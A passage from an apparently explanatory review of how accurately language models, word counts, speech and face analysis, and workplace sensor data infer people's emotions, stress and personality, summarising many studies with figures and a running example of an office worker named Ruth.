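MS_B is the variation between segments, MS_W is the variation between repeated runs on the same segment, and *k* is the number of runs, here four. A value of 1 means the runs agree perfectly, and a value near 0 means a single run does not reliably distinguish one segment from another. Krzemińska and colleagues count 0.9 or more as excellent.

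| Measure | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words in the current turn | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Overall valence (how positive or negative the emotion is) | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.926 |
| Empathy shown by the call-centre agent | 0.366 | 0.537 | 0.488 |
| Change in arousal (how calm or excited the emotion is) | 0.013 | −0.048 | 0.173 |

Only 31 of the 213 measures (14.6%) were excellent on all three models, and only nine of those also had nearly the same values whichever model produced them. The models were fairly consistent about whether a segment was positive or negative, but their estimates of changes in arousal were close to random. Some of the ICCs may instead be low because the measure barely varies between segments.

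The newer Gemini model was more repeatable overall, with 126 measures rated excellent compared with 46 for the older model. But among the measures meant for personalisation, the number rated excellent fell from 11 to 4. A company that switched models could therefore see its customers' scores change even if the customers themselves had not changed.

This small study tested the repeatability, not the accuracy, of models that are now well out of date. Nobody asked the callers how they had felt, so a model could have been wrong about a caller in the same way all four times. But poor repeatability limits accuracy. If a single run has a reliability of 0.5 and the labels have a reliability of 0.6, the correlation between them can be at most √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.55, even if the model's average answer matches the true state perfectly.

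Averaging several runs removes much of this noise. Averaging four runs raised the number of measures that were excellent on all three models from 31 to 89. However, only 19 of the 89 had nearly the same values on every model, because averaging does not remove a model's consistent biases.

### Missing evidence and misread evidence

When a model guesses wrongly, the trace may lack the necessary evidence, or the model may have misread the evidence that was there. Psychologists who study human judgement distinguish the two with the lens model, which grew out of the work of Egon Brunswik. In one example from *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, physicians judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides, and researchers compared the judgements with how long the patients lived. The usual version of the model, set out in *Brunswik's fundamental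 principle explained*, treats both the true outcome and the reader's judgement as weighted sums of the same clues, with different weights. If nothing beyond those sums connects the judgement to the outcome, then

accuracy = *R*_e × *G* × *R*_s

Accuracy is the correlation between the judgement and the outcome. *R*_e is how well the clues predict the outcome when weighted ideally, *G* is how closely the reader's weighting matches the ideal one, and *R*_s is how consistently the reader applies their own weighting.

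Suppose the clues in an inbox could predict stress with a correlation of at most 0.5. A model with a *G* of 0.8 and an *R*_s of 0.9 would reach 0.36, and even a perfect reader could reach only 0.5. If better clues allowed a correlation of 0.9, a model that scored 0.36 would be reading them badly and could improve much more. The score alone cannot show whether the clues are weak or the model reads them badly.

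| Change | If the model misreads the evidence | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model reads the same traces | Accuracy rises | Accuracy soon levels off |
| Several strong models read the same traces | They increasingly agree with the person's own account | They may agree with one another but not with the person |
| The same model gets new kinds of traces | Accuracy may hardly change | Accuracy can rise if the new traces reflect the state |

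Better reading can help a great deal when the evidence is present. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages, which contain information about an opponent's plans that becomes usable only when someone decrypts them.

Turgeman and Tirer show that processing can help an imperfect reader in much the same way. They analyse a simple classifier that learns from a limited number of examples to tell two groups apart. When each case consists of 1,000 measurements, the groups are well separated (four standard deviations apart), and the classifier has seen 100 examples from each, their formula gives an error rate of about 9.2%. Suitable processing that reduces the 1,000 measurements to 100 numbers lowers the error rate to about 3.0%. No processing can lower it below 2.3%, the error rate of the best possible classifier.

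Ding and colleagues' results suggest that both problems occur in private messages. When they searched for phrases people might use in a chat instead of the questionnaire's wording, the share of exactly correct answers about bad experiences with peers, such as insults and exclusion, rose from 62.1% to 74.9%. For questions about support from friends, it rose only from 27.0% to 28.2%, and predictions of the overall support score became less accurate. The search could find more insults because people had written them down, but finding more kind messages did not show how supported the recipient felt.

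Some errors looked more like misreading. One model gave a participant a score of 3.5 for how often they discussed mental health online, although the participant had reported 0. The model did not separate messages about the participant's own difficulties from those about friends' difficulties, and it misjudged how often the subject came up. A stronger model might avoid this mistake. The participant may also have under-reported, since the archive did contain such messages.

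Ding and colleagues conclude that a stronger model may interpret evidence more consistently but cannot supply an experience that the trace does not contain. They did not test how far accuracy would rise with much stronger models. The ten open models they used also could not process the photos or the call audio, so some of the evidence missing from the text may exist elsewhere on a participant's phone. If the messages, photos and calls all fit several states equally well, even a perfect reader would have to rely on the base rate or ask the person.

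## Feelings in written messages

Suppose Paul drops off a shoebox of unsorted receipts for the Harlow account and Ruth replies: "Hi Paul, thanks so much for the Harlow receipts. A whole shoebox of them, how lovely! Happy to have it all sorted by Monday. Best wishes, Ruth". She is annoyed about the shoebox and still dreads the account. Software can try to infer her feelings by counting emotion words, comparing the email's meaning with that of other texts, or asking a language model, but each method can misread this email.

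### Three ways to read one email

The simplest word-counting dictionaries count every listed word equally, so "annoyed" adds as much to an anger score as "furious". *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion* (Munin, Ong and colleagues, 2025) describes other dictionaries that give each word a weight, or that adjust for context so that "hardly annoyed" scores lower than "very annoyed!" If the dictionary lists "thanks", "lovely", "happy" and "best" as positive, 4 of Ruth's 27 words are positive (15%) and none are negative. But she would have written three of those four out of ordinary politeness in almost any mood.

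An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Software often compares two embeddings **a** and **b** by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A program could compare Ruth's email with model sentences such as "I am pleased" and "I am annoyed" and choose the closer one. Hu (2026) uses similarity to archetypal sentences, along with word categories and other features, to predict how pleasant and how energetic a writer feels. Irony is a problem for this method. People also write "How lovely!" when they are sincerely grateful for a present, so the email would probably be closer to "I am pleased".

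A language model can do better with the irony because it can use the general knowledge that bookkeepers don't enjoy shoeboxes of loose receipts. It might correctly report that Ruth sounds mildly annoyed. But nothing in the email reflects her dread of the account, so a model that mentioned dread would be guessing. The model could also recognize the irony but misjudge the feeling if Ruth and Paul make the same joke every month.

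### Whether readers agree with writers

Li and colleagues tested how well outsiders recognise the emotions in social media posts. They collected 729 posts from 123 users in the United States, who labelled each of their own posts with everything it expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people then labelled a screenshot of each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author in at least two of these. Five language models labelled the same screenshots.

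| Reader | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| People of similar background | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Other people | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models scored higher because they found more of the emotions the writers had chosen. When they named an emotion, they were no more likely to be right than readers with a background similar to the writer's. Sharing the writer's background helped readers only a little. When Li and colleagues scored readers individually, F1 was 0.30 for similar readers and 0.28 for the others. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

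Readers did best on posts with explicit wording, such as "happy" or "thank you", and badly on posts with few emotional cues. One author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." and labelled it with love, excitement and optimism. Other authors chose "neutral" for posts with plainly emotional language. Many of the difficult posts came from Reddit discussions, and readers had not seen the rest of the conversation.

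The writers labelled what their posts expressed, which may differ from what they felt. Ruth might label her email "gratitude" because she wanted Paul to read it that way, and a model that answered "gratitude" would be scored as correct. Some posts were also up to a year old, so their writers may have been rereading them much as a stranger would. The F1 of 0.40 therefore measures agreement about what the posts expressed, and agreement about what the writers felt could well be lower.

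Another way to get writers' own labels is to use emotions they have already named. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) collected 33,679 Reddit posts in which writers named 251 different emotions. This method doesn't rely on an outside reader, but it leaves out everyone who, like Ruth, doesn't name the feeling.

Li and colleagues used models from around 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with newer models in *CAREBench*. They collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events from people in the United States and Britain, who also labelled their own emotions. Five outside readers labelled each of 500 accounts.

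| Measure | Human readers | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotions, average F1 per story | 0.564 | 0.630 | 0.639 |
| Positive emotions, average F1 per story | 0.615 | 0.556 | 0.490 |
| Positive emotions, F1 with all labels pooled | 0.525 | 0.517 | 0.535 |

The newer models identified negative emotions better than human readers did. For positive emotions, whether the models did better depends on how one averages the scores, and they often missed hope and gratitude. The models also tended to do worse when they first explained how the person must have seen the event. GPT-5.2's average F1 for negative emotions fell by 0.103, possibly because the models' explanations tended to exaggerate the emotion.

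These scores are higher than those in the earlier study, but the task was also easier in some ways. Participants chose events that mattered to them, and a chatbot drew out the details with guided questions. Their accounts therefore explained what had happened and why it mattered, while a post about a dove or an email about receipts usually doesn't explain either. So the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from better models.

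### When people write about how they feel

Language models also do fairly well when someone has asked the writer about their mood. A 2026 research competition used short essays and lists of feeling words that American service workers wrote in answer to the question "How are you feeling?" The workers then rated how pleasant (valence) and how energetic (arousal) they felt. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, which used GPT-5. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.667 with the workers' valence ratings and 0.554 with their arousal ratings. A simple embedding-based baseline reached 0.557 and 0.299. *Khaleesiyali at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Tee, 2026) describes an entry that added an emotion dictionary to an embedding-based model and reached an average correlation of 0.547.

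If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.667 puts about 73% of entries on the correct side of the average, compared with 50% by chance. This is close to a best case, because the writers were trying to put their feelings into words.

Even then, people use the same words differently. One worker wrote "Happy, Excited, Motivation, Energy, Mindful" and rated their valence 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, the midpoint. A model given only other people's entries predicted 4. Given this worker's earlier entries and ratings, it predicted 2. A model given examples of Ruth's usual writing could likewise learn to ignore her "happy to".

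On average, though, personal examples helped less than this case suggests. In Hryhoryeva and colleagues' development tests with a different model, the best correlation for valence was 0.661 with personal examples and 0.657 without. Personal history may matter more for arousal, where GPT-5 did best on workers whose earlier entries it had seen.

### Everyday messages and momentary mood

Most messages aren't about the writer's mood. Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues studied such messages for *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* (2022), using a phone keyboard that recorded what people typed. For two weeks, the participants, mostly young Dutch-speaking adults, also reported how they felt when their phones prompted them ten times a day. The researchers compared each answer with everything the person had typed in the half hour before and the half hour after it,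 which gave them 3,929 one-hour windows from 59 people.

The significant correlations between writing and feelings were only 0.05 to 0.10 in size. People typed less when they felt better, and typed more and used "I" more often when they were stressed. After correction for multiple comparisons, positive and negative emotion words had no significant correlation with any of the seven feelings. Typing speed and the number of corrections did not help either. Models that combined words and typing patterns explained at most about 2% of the variation in any feeling. Short voice recordings, in which the same people described what they had been doing and how it made them feel, worked better but still explained only about 10% of the variation in happiness.

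Carlier and colleagues counted words, so a language model might have learned more from the same messages. Evidence from Facebook makes this plausible. *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) reports four experience-sampling studies of young adults. Their use of emotion words on Facebook neither predicted nor was predicted by how they felt during the day. However, human judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were consistently predicted how the writers felt, so the posts contained evidence about feelings that the word counts missed.

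When Kross and colleagues simulated larger samples, the link between emotion words and feelings became statistically significant, but in three of the six models they simulated, it ran opposite to the direction theory predicts. A company with millions of messages could therefore find a highly significant pattern and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

How well word scores match people's feelings seems to depend more on the situation in which they speak or write than on the choice of dictionary. Munin and colleagues compared several dictionaries on three collections of text. In one, 49 people talked to a camera for about two minutes at a time about the best and worst events of their lives, then watched the recordings and rated how they had felt. All six word-based measures of valence correlated with these ratings, at 0.51 to 0.64. For 602 written accounts of a time when the writer had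 rejected someone, correlations with remembered feelings were only 0.07 to 0.20. In video conversations between strangers lasting about 30 minutes, no link between word scores and self-reports held up in both samples.

Munin and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak correlations in conversations. A single rating may be a poor summary of half an hour, or people may use emotion words to report their own feelings mainly when asked for an emotional story. In an ordinary conversation, a person may say "terrible" about the traffic. The second explanation fits the keyboard study, where the correlations were tiny even though each rating was about a single moment.

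The selection of recordings probably matters too. The researchers who made the short monologues kept only those that told a clear emotional story, ranging from very good events to very bad ones. Polite first conversations probably varied much less in mood, which would lower any correlation. The word scores for the monologues also agreed slightly better with outside observers (0.55 to 0.73) than with the speakers themselves, as expected if words mainly show how a person comes across.

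A change in someone's wording may also be a poor guide to a change in mood. In the *GenAI-DBT* (2026) trial, people practised mindfulness skills with either a specialised AI program or a general chatbot. The first group's writing became more positive than the second group's, but the difference in self-reported mood was not statistically significant. Participants reported their mood by choosing an emoji, which may have been too coarse to detect a small difference.

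Some feelings are easier to recognise because writers want the recipient to notice them. In the 2,148 customer-service chats collected for *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, participants' own labels matched those of outside readers best for neutral messages, gratitude and anger. A customer with a complaint has good reason to make their anger obvious. Results from customer service may therefore overstate how well feelings can be recognised in work emails, where someone like Ruth has good reason to hide her anger from her manager.

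### Personality and averaging

A single conversation does not seem to be enough to infer a person's traits. Traits are still easier to find evidence for than moods, since everything a person writes or says can be evidence about a trait. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three language models transcripts of interviews with American adults about recent emotional and social experiences. The models had to predict each person's answers to a ten-question personality test and scores on five broad traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness.

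No correlation was higher than 0.27. Among the five traits, only conscientiousness exceeded 0.15, with a best result of 0.25. The test has only ten questions for five traits, so errors in the test probably lowered the correlations. But even if its reliability were only 0.6, the corrected correlation for conscientiousness would be about 0.32. One model nevertheless made nearly the same inaccurate predictions in each of three runs, with intraclass correlations for the five traits ranging from 0.81 to 1.00.

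Most correlations were below 0.06 with about 100 tokens of transcript and rose to as much as 0.22 with 1,000 tokens. Using the full transcript did no better, possibly because additional text from the same interview still shows the person in only one situation.

Text from many occasions should help more, because passing moods partly cancel out. Lasting differences between people made up about 27% of the variation in Harry and colleagues' combined scores for Reddit posts. If the rest varies independently from post to post, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over *n* posts:

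reliability = 0.27*n* / (1 + 0.27(*n* − 1))

The result is 0.27 for one post, 0.53 for three and 0.79 for ten, but this only measures how consistently the average separates one person from another. If Ruth is polite in every email, her average will reliably make her look cheerful and agreeable, even if she isn't. Averaging also hides her mood at any given time, so the average of ten emails might show that she usually sounds cheerful, but not how she felt about the shoebox.

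Studies that average people's language over weeks or months have had mixed results. *Sharing feelings online* (Settanni and Marengo, 2015) found that, among 201 Italian Facebook users, those with more symptoms of depression and anxiety expressed negative emotions more often in their posts. *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics* found no significant link between depression and the average share of emotion words in 29 Facebook users' posts. It did find a link with how much the share of negative words changed from one post to the next, which accounted for 19% of the differences in depression scores. With so few people and several measures tested, this link could easily be due to chance.

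Carlier and colleagues found no significant correlations between typing and mood when they averaged each person's data over the two weeks. But with 59 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.26 to be significant even before correction for multiple comparisons, so the study could have missed a modest link.

AI writing tools may weaken such links further. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) measured how well word use reflected personality before and after language models rewrote people's texts. The correlation between the use of "I" and openness to experience was −0.13 in the original texts and −0.07 after Gemini or Llama 3 rephrased them. When the models were told to correct only syntax and grammar, the correlation remained between −0.09 and −0.14. If Ruth asks an assistant to rephrase her email before she sends it, Paul's software will analyse wording that is partly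 the assistant's.

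## Feelings in voice recordings and images

On Friday Ruth sent her sister a 14-second voice note saying she would ring on Sunday. Her words express no feeling, so any clue to her mood must come from her slow, quiet speech. Photos and videos also record what a written message leaves out, such as faces and surroundings.

### How software turns speech into numbers

Speech-recognition software can produce a transcript of the note, which a language model processes like any other text. The transcript preserves Ruth's words but almost nothing of how she spoke. Researchers have traditionally captured the sound by measuring prosody, meaning the pitch, loudness and rhythm of speech. One standard set of measures, eGeMAPS, describes each recording with 88 numbers.

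A newer option is a speech embedding. A neural network trained on large amounts of audio converts each brief slice of the recording into a list of numbers, and software averages these lists over the whole recording. The result reflects some of the meaning of the words as well as the sound, so an accurate prediction from it does not show that tone of voice matters. Similarly, when a multimodal language model that takes in audio directly labels a caller as sad, the label may be based on what the caller said.

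### A spoken diary by 934 students

*Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* (Koch, Harari and colleagues, 2026) compares these kinds of input using recordings that psychology students at the University of Texas at Austin made in autumn 2018. Three times a day for three weeks, an app asked the students to rate how content and how sad they felt, each from 0 to 3, and how much energy they had, from 0 to 4. The researchers treated energy as a measure of arousal. The students then recorded a short clip describing their situation and their "current thoughts and feelings".

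The researchers started with 21,027 recordings. They removed 5,431 with fewer than ten words or less than five seconds of speech, and another 3,311 in which software detected more than one speaker. This left 12,285 recordings by 934 students, averaging 25 seconds of speech and 57 words. The researchers trained statistical models to predict the ratings from the recordings of nine-tenths of the students, then tested them on the remaining tenth. They repeated this with different splits, so no model was tested on a student whose recordings were used to train it. The table gives the median correlation between predicted and reported feelings.

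| Input | Contentment | Arousal | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything combined | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Text embeddings of the transcript | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Word counts (LIWC) | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Speech embeddings | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Pitch, loudness and similar measures | 0.15 | 0.11 | None |

Words provided most of the predictive information. Adding all the other inputs to the text embeddings raised the correlation by only 0.01 for contentment and 0.03 for arousal. For sadness, the model that used only vocal measures made nearly the same prediction for every recording, so the researchers could not calculate a correlation. Differences between phones, microphones and recording distances may have obscured vocal cues that would be clearer in a laboratory. Sadness may have been hard to predict partly because the students reported so little of it, 0.49 out of 3 on average.

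Koch and colleagues also replaced 68 explicit emotion words, such as "happy" and "angry", with a neutral marker. The correlations fell by 0.05 to 0.07 for word counts but by only 0.02 to 0.04 for text embeddings, which could still reflect the rest of what a student said about the situation. The remaining signal was not necessarily subtle, however, because a student who said "I can't take any more of this" was describing a feeling fairly directly without using any obvious emotion word.

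The models may have succeeded partly by recognising students who were generally more content, rather than moments when a student was more content than usual. Koch and colleagues note that their test measures how well the models work on new people, not how well they track changes in one person's feelings. Tracking those changes would be necessary to tell whether a student felt worse on Friday than on Monday.

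### The prompt and the age of the software

Asking students to talk about their feelings probably made the task easier, but the text and speech networks, RoBERTa (2019) and wav2vec 2.0 (2020), are old and probably limited the results. In the 2026 competition on written descriptions of mood, GPT-5's correlation with self-rated valence was 0.11 higher than that of a simple embedding-based baseline. As a rough estimate, a similar improvement here would raise the figure for contentment from 0.37 to nearly 0.5.

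Removing the prompt could weaken the results by more than that. Expressed as correlations, Carlier and colleagues' results fell from about 0.32 for prompted voice recordings to at most 0.14 for the same people's ordinary typing, although speaking and typing also differ in other ways.

A current model would therefore probably score above 0.37 on the same diary recordings, while the older software would probably score below it on everyday voice notes. How well a current model would do on everyday voice notes is uncertain. Ruth's note would be difficult because she mentions only a phone call, and the vocal measures that might reveal her mood were the weakest input in the study.

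### Learning from listeners instead of speakers

Most emotion-recognition software learns from recordings that outside listeners have labelled. El-Tawil and colleagues tested whether such software can predict speakers' own ratings. They trained models on part of a 237-hour collection of podcast speech labelled by listeners. They then applied the models to unacted monologues and acted conversations in which both the speakers and outsiders had rated the emotion.

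In the monologues, the audio model's ratings of how calm or excited people were had a concordance of 0.48 with the listeners' ratings but only 0.03 with the speakers' own. The text models' ratings of how positive or negative people felt had a concordance of more than 0.6 with the listeners' ratings but about 0.3 with the speakers'. In the acted conversations, where the speakers had rated themselves from the recordings, the audio model's concordance on both measures was less than 0.1 lower with speakers than with listeners.

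Acted speech can also be poor training data. After further training on the actors' self-ratings, the audio model's concordance with the monologue speakers on positive and negative feeling fell from 0.26 to 0.04. The model had probably learned cues that people use in performances but not in ordinary speech.

Results were much better for monologues that seemed to matter to the speaker. A language model rated the personal significance of each monologue from 1 to 5 and predicted how positive or negative the speaker felt. Its predictions had a concordance with the speakers' own ratings of 0.8 for monologues rated 5, 0.49 for those rated 4, and almost zero for those rated 1 or 2. El-Tawil and colleagues suggest that people show their feelings more openly when a subject matters to them.

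Stories rated more significant may also have involved stronger emotions. The researchers found almost no correlation between significance and how positive the speaker felt, but that correlation could miss the pattern if very happy and very unhappy stories were both rated significant. A group with more extreme moods would have a higher concordance even if the model were no more accurate on each recording.

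### Whether faces show feelings

Psychologists disagree on how much facial expressions reveal about emotion. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, examined the common belief that each basic emotion has its own expression, such as a scowl for anger. They accept that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but argue that people also express anger in many other ways and scowl for many other reasons.

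The likelihood ratio for a scowl as evidence of anger is how often angry people scowl divided by how often other people do. Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which the expected face appeared in an average of 19% of emotional episodes. Most studies did not report how often the same face appeared without the emotion. If it appeared in 1% of other episodes, the ratio would be 19 and the face would be strong evidence of the emotion, but if it also appeared in 19% of them, the ratio would be 1 and the face would be no evidence at all.

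A smile that raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, known as a Duchenne smile, is supposed to be a sign of real happiness. In one study that Barrett and colleagues describe, only eight of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match smiled this way, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time. People can also produce this smile deliberately. Ruth's smile in the party photo could therefore reflect enjoyment, friendliness towards her colleagues, or awareness that someone was taking a picture.

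Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) later calculated an average effect of only 0.13 for how often the full expected expression accompanies an emotion, and concluded that there was no meaningful association. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply, argues that the same analyses show an association up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology.

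Part of this dispute is about what counts as a strong association. The meta-analysis that Barrett and colleagues cite also found an average correlation of 0.32 between the intensity of an expression and the measure of emotion. That is respectable for a psychological theory, but guessing from someone's expression whether their emotion is above or below average would be right only about 60% of the time.

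### Evidence for more consistent expressions

In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Keltner and Cordaro defend the link between emotion and expression but accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. They argue for studying the voice, gaze, touch and movement as well. Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 articles in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* and concluded that people produce largely the same expressions across cultures.

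Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, asked 163 Dutch speakers to describe on camera times when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. Nine emotions had facial patterns that distinguished them from all the others. Smiling was characteristic of only eight emotions, while interest involved turning the head and determination raising the chin. Five emotions, including admiration, had no specific facial movement. Software that treats smiling as the measure of positive feeling would miss much of it. The participants chose the few seconds in which they thought they had shown each emotion most strongly, so the patterns are probably fainter in ordinary video.

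The largest of these studies partly supports both sides. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos, along with reports of what the viewers felt. They used the viewers' faces to predict the average feelings each video produced. Predictions from one viewer's face per video had a correlation with those averages of 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. When the researchers averaged many faces per video, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80, after a correction for the limited number of viewers.

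Faces thus contain consistent information about how a video affects an audience, but a single face contains little of it. Even the lower figures may overstate how informative faces are in everyday life, because the instructions included "Use your face expressively". The researchers added this after some people in pilot tests suppressed their reactions. The predictions also concerned what viewers felt on average, so they do not show how well a face reveals that person's own feelings.

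Smaller studies have compared people's facial expressions with their own ratings. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* found strong correlations between automated face scores and self-rated joy when people watched joyful videos, but no significant correlation for sadness. In *Visual Harmony and Complexity Shape Subjective Judgments More than Detectable Overt Attention*, software measured the expressions of 40 people as they looked at images. The software's happiness scores had a correlation of −0.08 with how pleasant the viewers found the images, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Software may detect obvious amusement but miss mild pleasure or quiet sadness.

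### Why high scores on video clips can mislead

Multimodal models can score well on standard collections of emotional video. According to the survey *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025), Emotion-LLaMA labelled 77% of clips correctly on DFEW, a collection of film scenes with annotator labels. Its accuracy on the worst-recognised of the seven emotions was only 3%, but that emotion was rare, so it had little effect on overall accuracy.

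Annotators label a clip using only what they see, hear or infer from it, so a model given the same clip has nearly everything it needs to match their labels. A felt emotion may leave no sign in the clip, so a model that matches annotator labels well may still predict feelings poorly. Film scenes make the labels even easier to match, because actors want the audience to understand the character. Barrett and colleagues found that people make the expected facial expressions much more reliably when they pose an emotion than when they experience one.

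Models do worse on the classroom clips that Yuan and colleagues collected, where nobody was acting. The best single model had an average F1 of 0.27 across behaviour, self-evaluation and emotion. A system of three cooperating models that the researchers designed for this task reached 0.43 for emotion, compared with about 0.20 for always answering "neutral". The researchers had blurred the students' faces to protect their privacy, and the models are now dated, so acting does not explain the whole difference from the film scenes.

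*Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test that addresses hidden feelings directly, with 3,746 questions about 646 video clips. In one clip, a customer tells a shop assistant that he is going to steal a pair of shoes, and the assistant remains friendly. The correct answer is that the assistant is surprised and anxious but wants to stay professional. Models often mistook the displayed behaviour for the real feeling, and they performed well below people overall.

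This test rewards a model for considering what a situation means to someone, which is better than matching smiles to happiness. But annotators inferred the assistant's anxiety from the scene, without his own account of what he felt, and a different assistant might have been amused or bored. A model could therefore reach human performance on the test and still be wrong about what the people in the clips felt.

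### Smiles and surroundings in everyday images

Phone cameras can record faces far more often than people answer questionnaires. In *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being in everyday life*, Poh, Liao and colleagues (2025) analysed 405,448 eight-second clips that the phones of 233 American adults had recorded over a week. The participants knew about the recording but not that researchers would measure their smiles. Smiling was weakest on Mondays and strongest on Sundays, and its weekly pattern correlated at 0.92 with happiness in a national poll.

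That correlation compares only seven daily averages, and the poll and the clips covered different people. Any measure that rises at weekends could correlate well with the poll, even if it revealed nothing about individuals. Poh and colleagues did not ask participants how they felt. The smile detector agreed with human raters on 90.8% of test images, but the raters had judged only whether each face was smiling.

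Photos without faces may also contain clues to how people feel. Rominger, Schwerdtfeger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the human visual exposome with vision language models*, asked 106 adults to photograph their surroundings up to seven times a day for a week and to report how they felt. The model Llama 4 then rated how green the scene was in each of the 2,674 photos. Its ratings closely followed the participants' own ratings of greenness, and were also related to positive mood, but far more weakly.

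The study's test statistics convert to approximate correlations of 0.66 for greenness and 0.05 for positive mood at the time of the photo. The same model analyzed the same photos for both, but greenness, unlike mood, is visible in a photo. People whose photos were greener on average also reported less chronic stress, with a correlation of −0.21.

Rominger and colleagues then had the model rate the photos for 997 features that earlier research had linked to mood or stress. Up to 33% of the features had a statistically significant correlation with momentary feelings in the expected direction. This is far more than chance would produce, but many of the features probably overlap, and with 2,674 photos even a correlation of about 0.04 can be significant. The direction of cause is also unclear. A walk in the park may improve someone's mood, but people may also be more likely to take one when they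 already feel well.

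## Stress in calendars, message timing and sensor data

Software can look for signs of stress without reading messages or looking at photos. Ruth's calendar shows when her meetings start and end, her email account records when she sends each message, and her phone and watch log typing, movement and sleep. The table shows what a program might compute for the Wednesday when she accepted the Harlow account.

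| Measure | How software computes it | Ruth's Wednesday | An explanation other than stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting load | Adds up the lengths of accepted meetings | 4 hours 30 minutes | A training day that she enjoyed |
| Gaps between meetings | Subtracts the end of one from the start of the next | 10 and 15 minutes | She grouped them to keep the afternoon free |
| Late messages | Counts messages sent after 22:00 | 1 | She likes working at night |
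| Reply delay | Subtracts the time a message arrived from the time she answered | 7 hours 20 minutes | She wanted to check her workload first |
| Typing rhythm | Measures pauses between key presses and the share of deletions | 12% deletions, usually 8% | A new keyboard |
| Movement | Counts steps | 2,900 | Rain |
| Sleep | Estimates it from movement and heart rate | 5 hours 40 minutes | A noisy flatmate |

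Each number, like the late email, is evidence of stress only if it is more common when people are stressed. In theory, this might be true of typing. The psychologist Jasmine Kerr, quoted in People Matters, says that stress makes it harder for the brain to process information, which also affects motor skills. But the effect may be too small to be useful outside the laboratory. In Carlier and colleagues' keyboard study, neither typing speed nor the number of corrections helped predict how people felt.

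### Remote workers and their own stress ratings

In *Advancing the Understanding and Measurement of Workplace Stress in Remote Information Workers*, Morshed, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) tested many of these measures on 46 employees of a large technology company. For four weeks, software logged their email counts, calendars, computer use and webcam images. About once an hour, the employees rated how stressed they had been over the previous 30 minutes, which produced 4,747 ratings. The researchers divided each person's ratings as evenly as possible into low and high stress and trained models to tell the two apart.

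| Input | Average F1 for momentary stress |
|---|---|
| Everything combined | 78% |
| Workers' own reports of last night's sleep | 72% |
| Facial movements | 68% |
| Heart rate and breathing, estimated from the webcam | 63% |
| Email | 58% |
| Applications, keyboard and mouse | 57% |
| Calendar | 48% |
| Random guessing | 48% |

Calendar data did not help identify momentary stress, but it did somewhat better for stress over a whole day (56%, compared with 49% for random guessing). Email data helped modestly. The most useful input was the workers' own reports of how they had slept, which were not collected automatically.

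The 78% also depends on an easy test. The researchers split ratings randomly between training and testing, so a model could train on someone's stress at 14:00 and 16:00 and then be tested on 15:00. All three ratings would share the same answers about last night's sleep, which a model could use to identify the day. This shortcut probably explains only part of the result, because sleep reports also predicted whole-day stress, which was rated only once a day, fairly well (68%). When Morshed and colleagues tested their models on workers who were not in the training data, F1 fell to 46%, slightly below random guessing.

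### The Tesserae project

A much larger project, Tesserae, recruited office workers across the United States. *Toward Robust Stress Prediction in the Age of Wearables* (Booth, Vrzakova and colleagues, 2022) analysed 28,226 daily stress ratings from 597 of them. The participants wore a Garmin fitness band and installed a phone app, and small Bluetooth transmitters showed when they were at home or at their desks. The researchers computed 488 measures from these sources and weather data. They tested their models only on people who were not in the training data.

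The correlation between each participant's predicted and reported stress across days averaged 0.19 for the best model, compared with 0.05 for the same kind of model trained after shuffling each person's ratings. By the formula used earlier for groups of people, a correlation of 0.19 would place about 56% of a person's days on the correct side of that person's average. The best model's typical error was no smaller than that of the shuffled version. The stress score that Garmin shows its customers had an average correlation of 0.00 with what participants reported.

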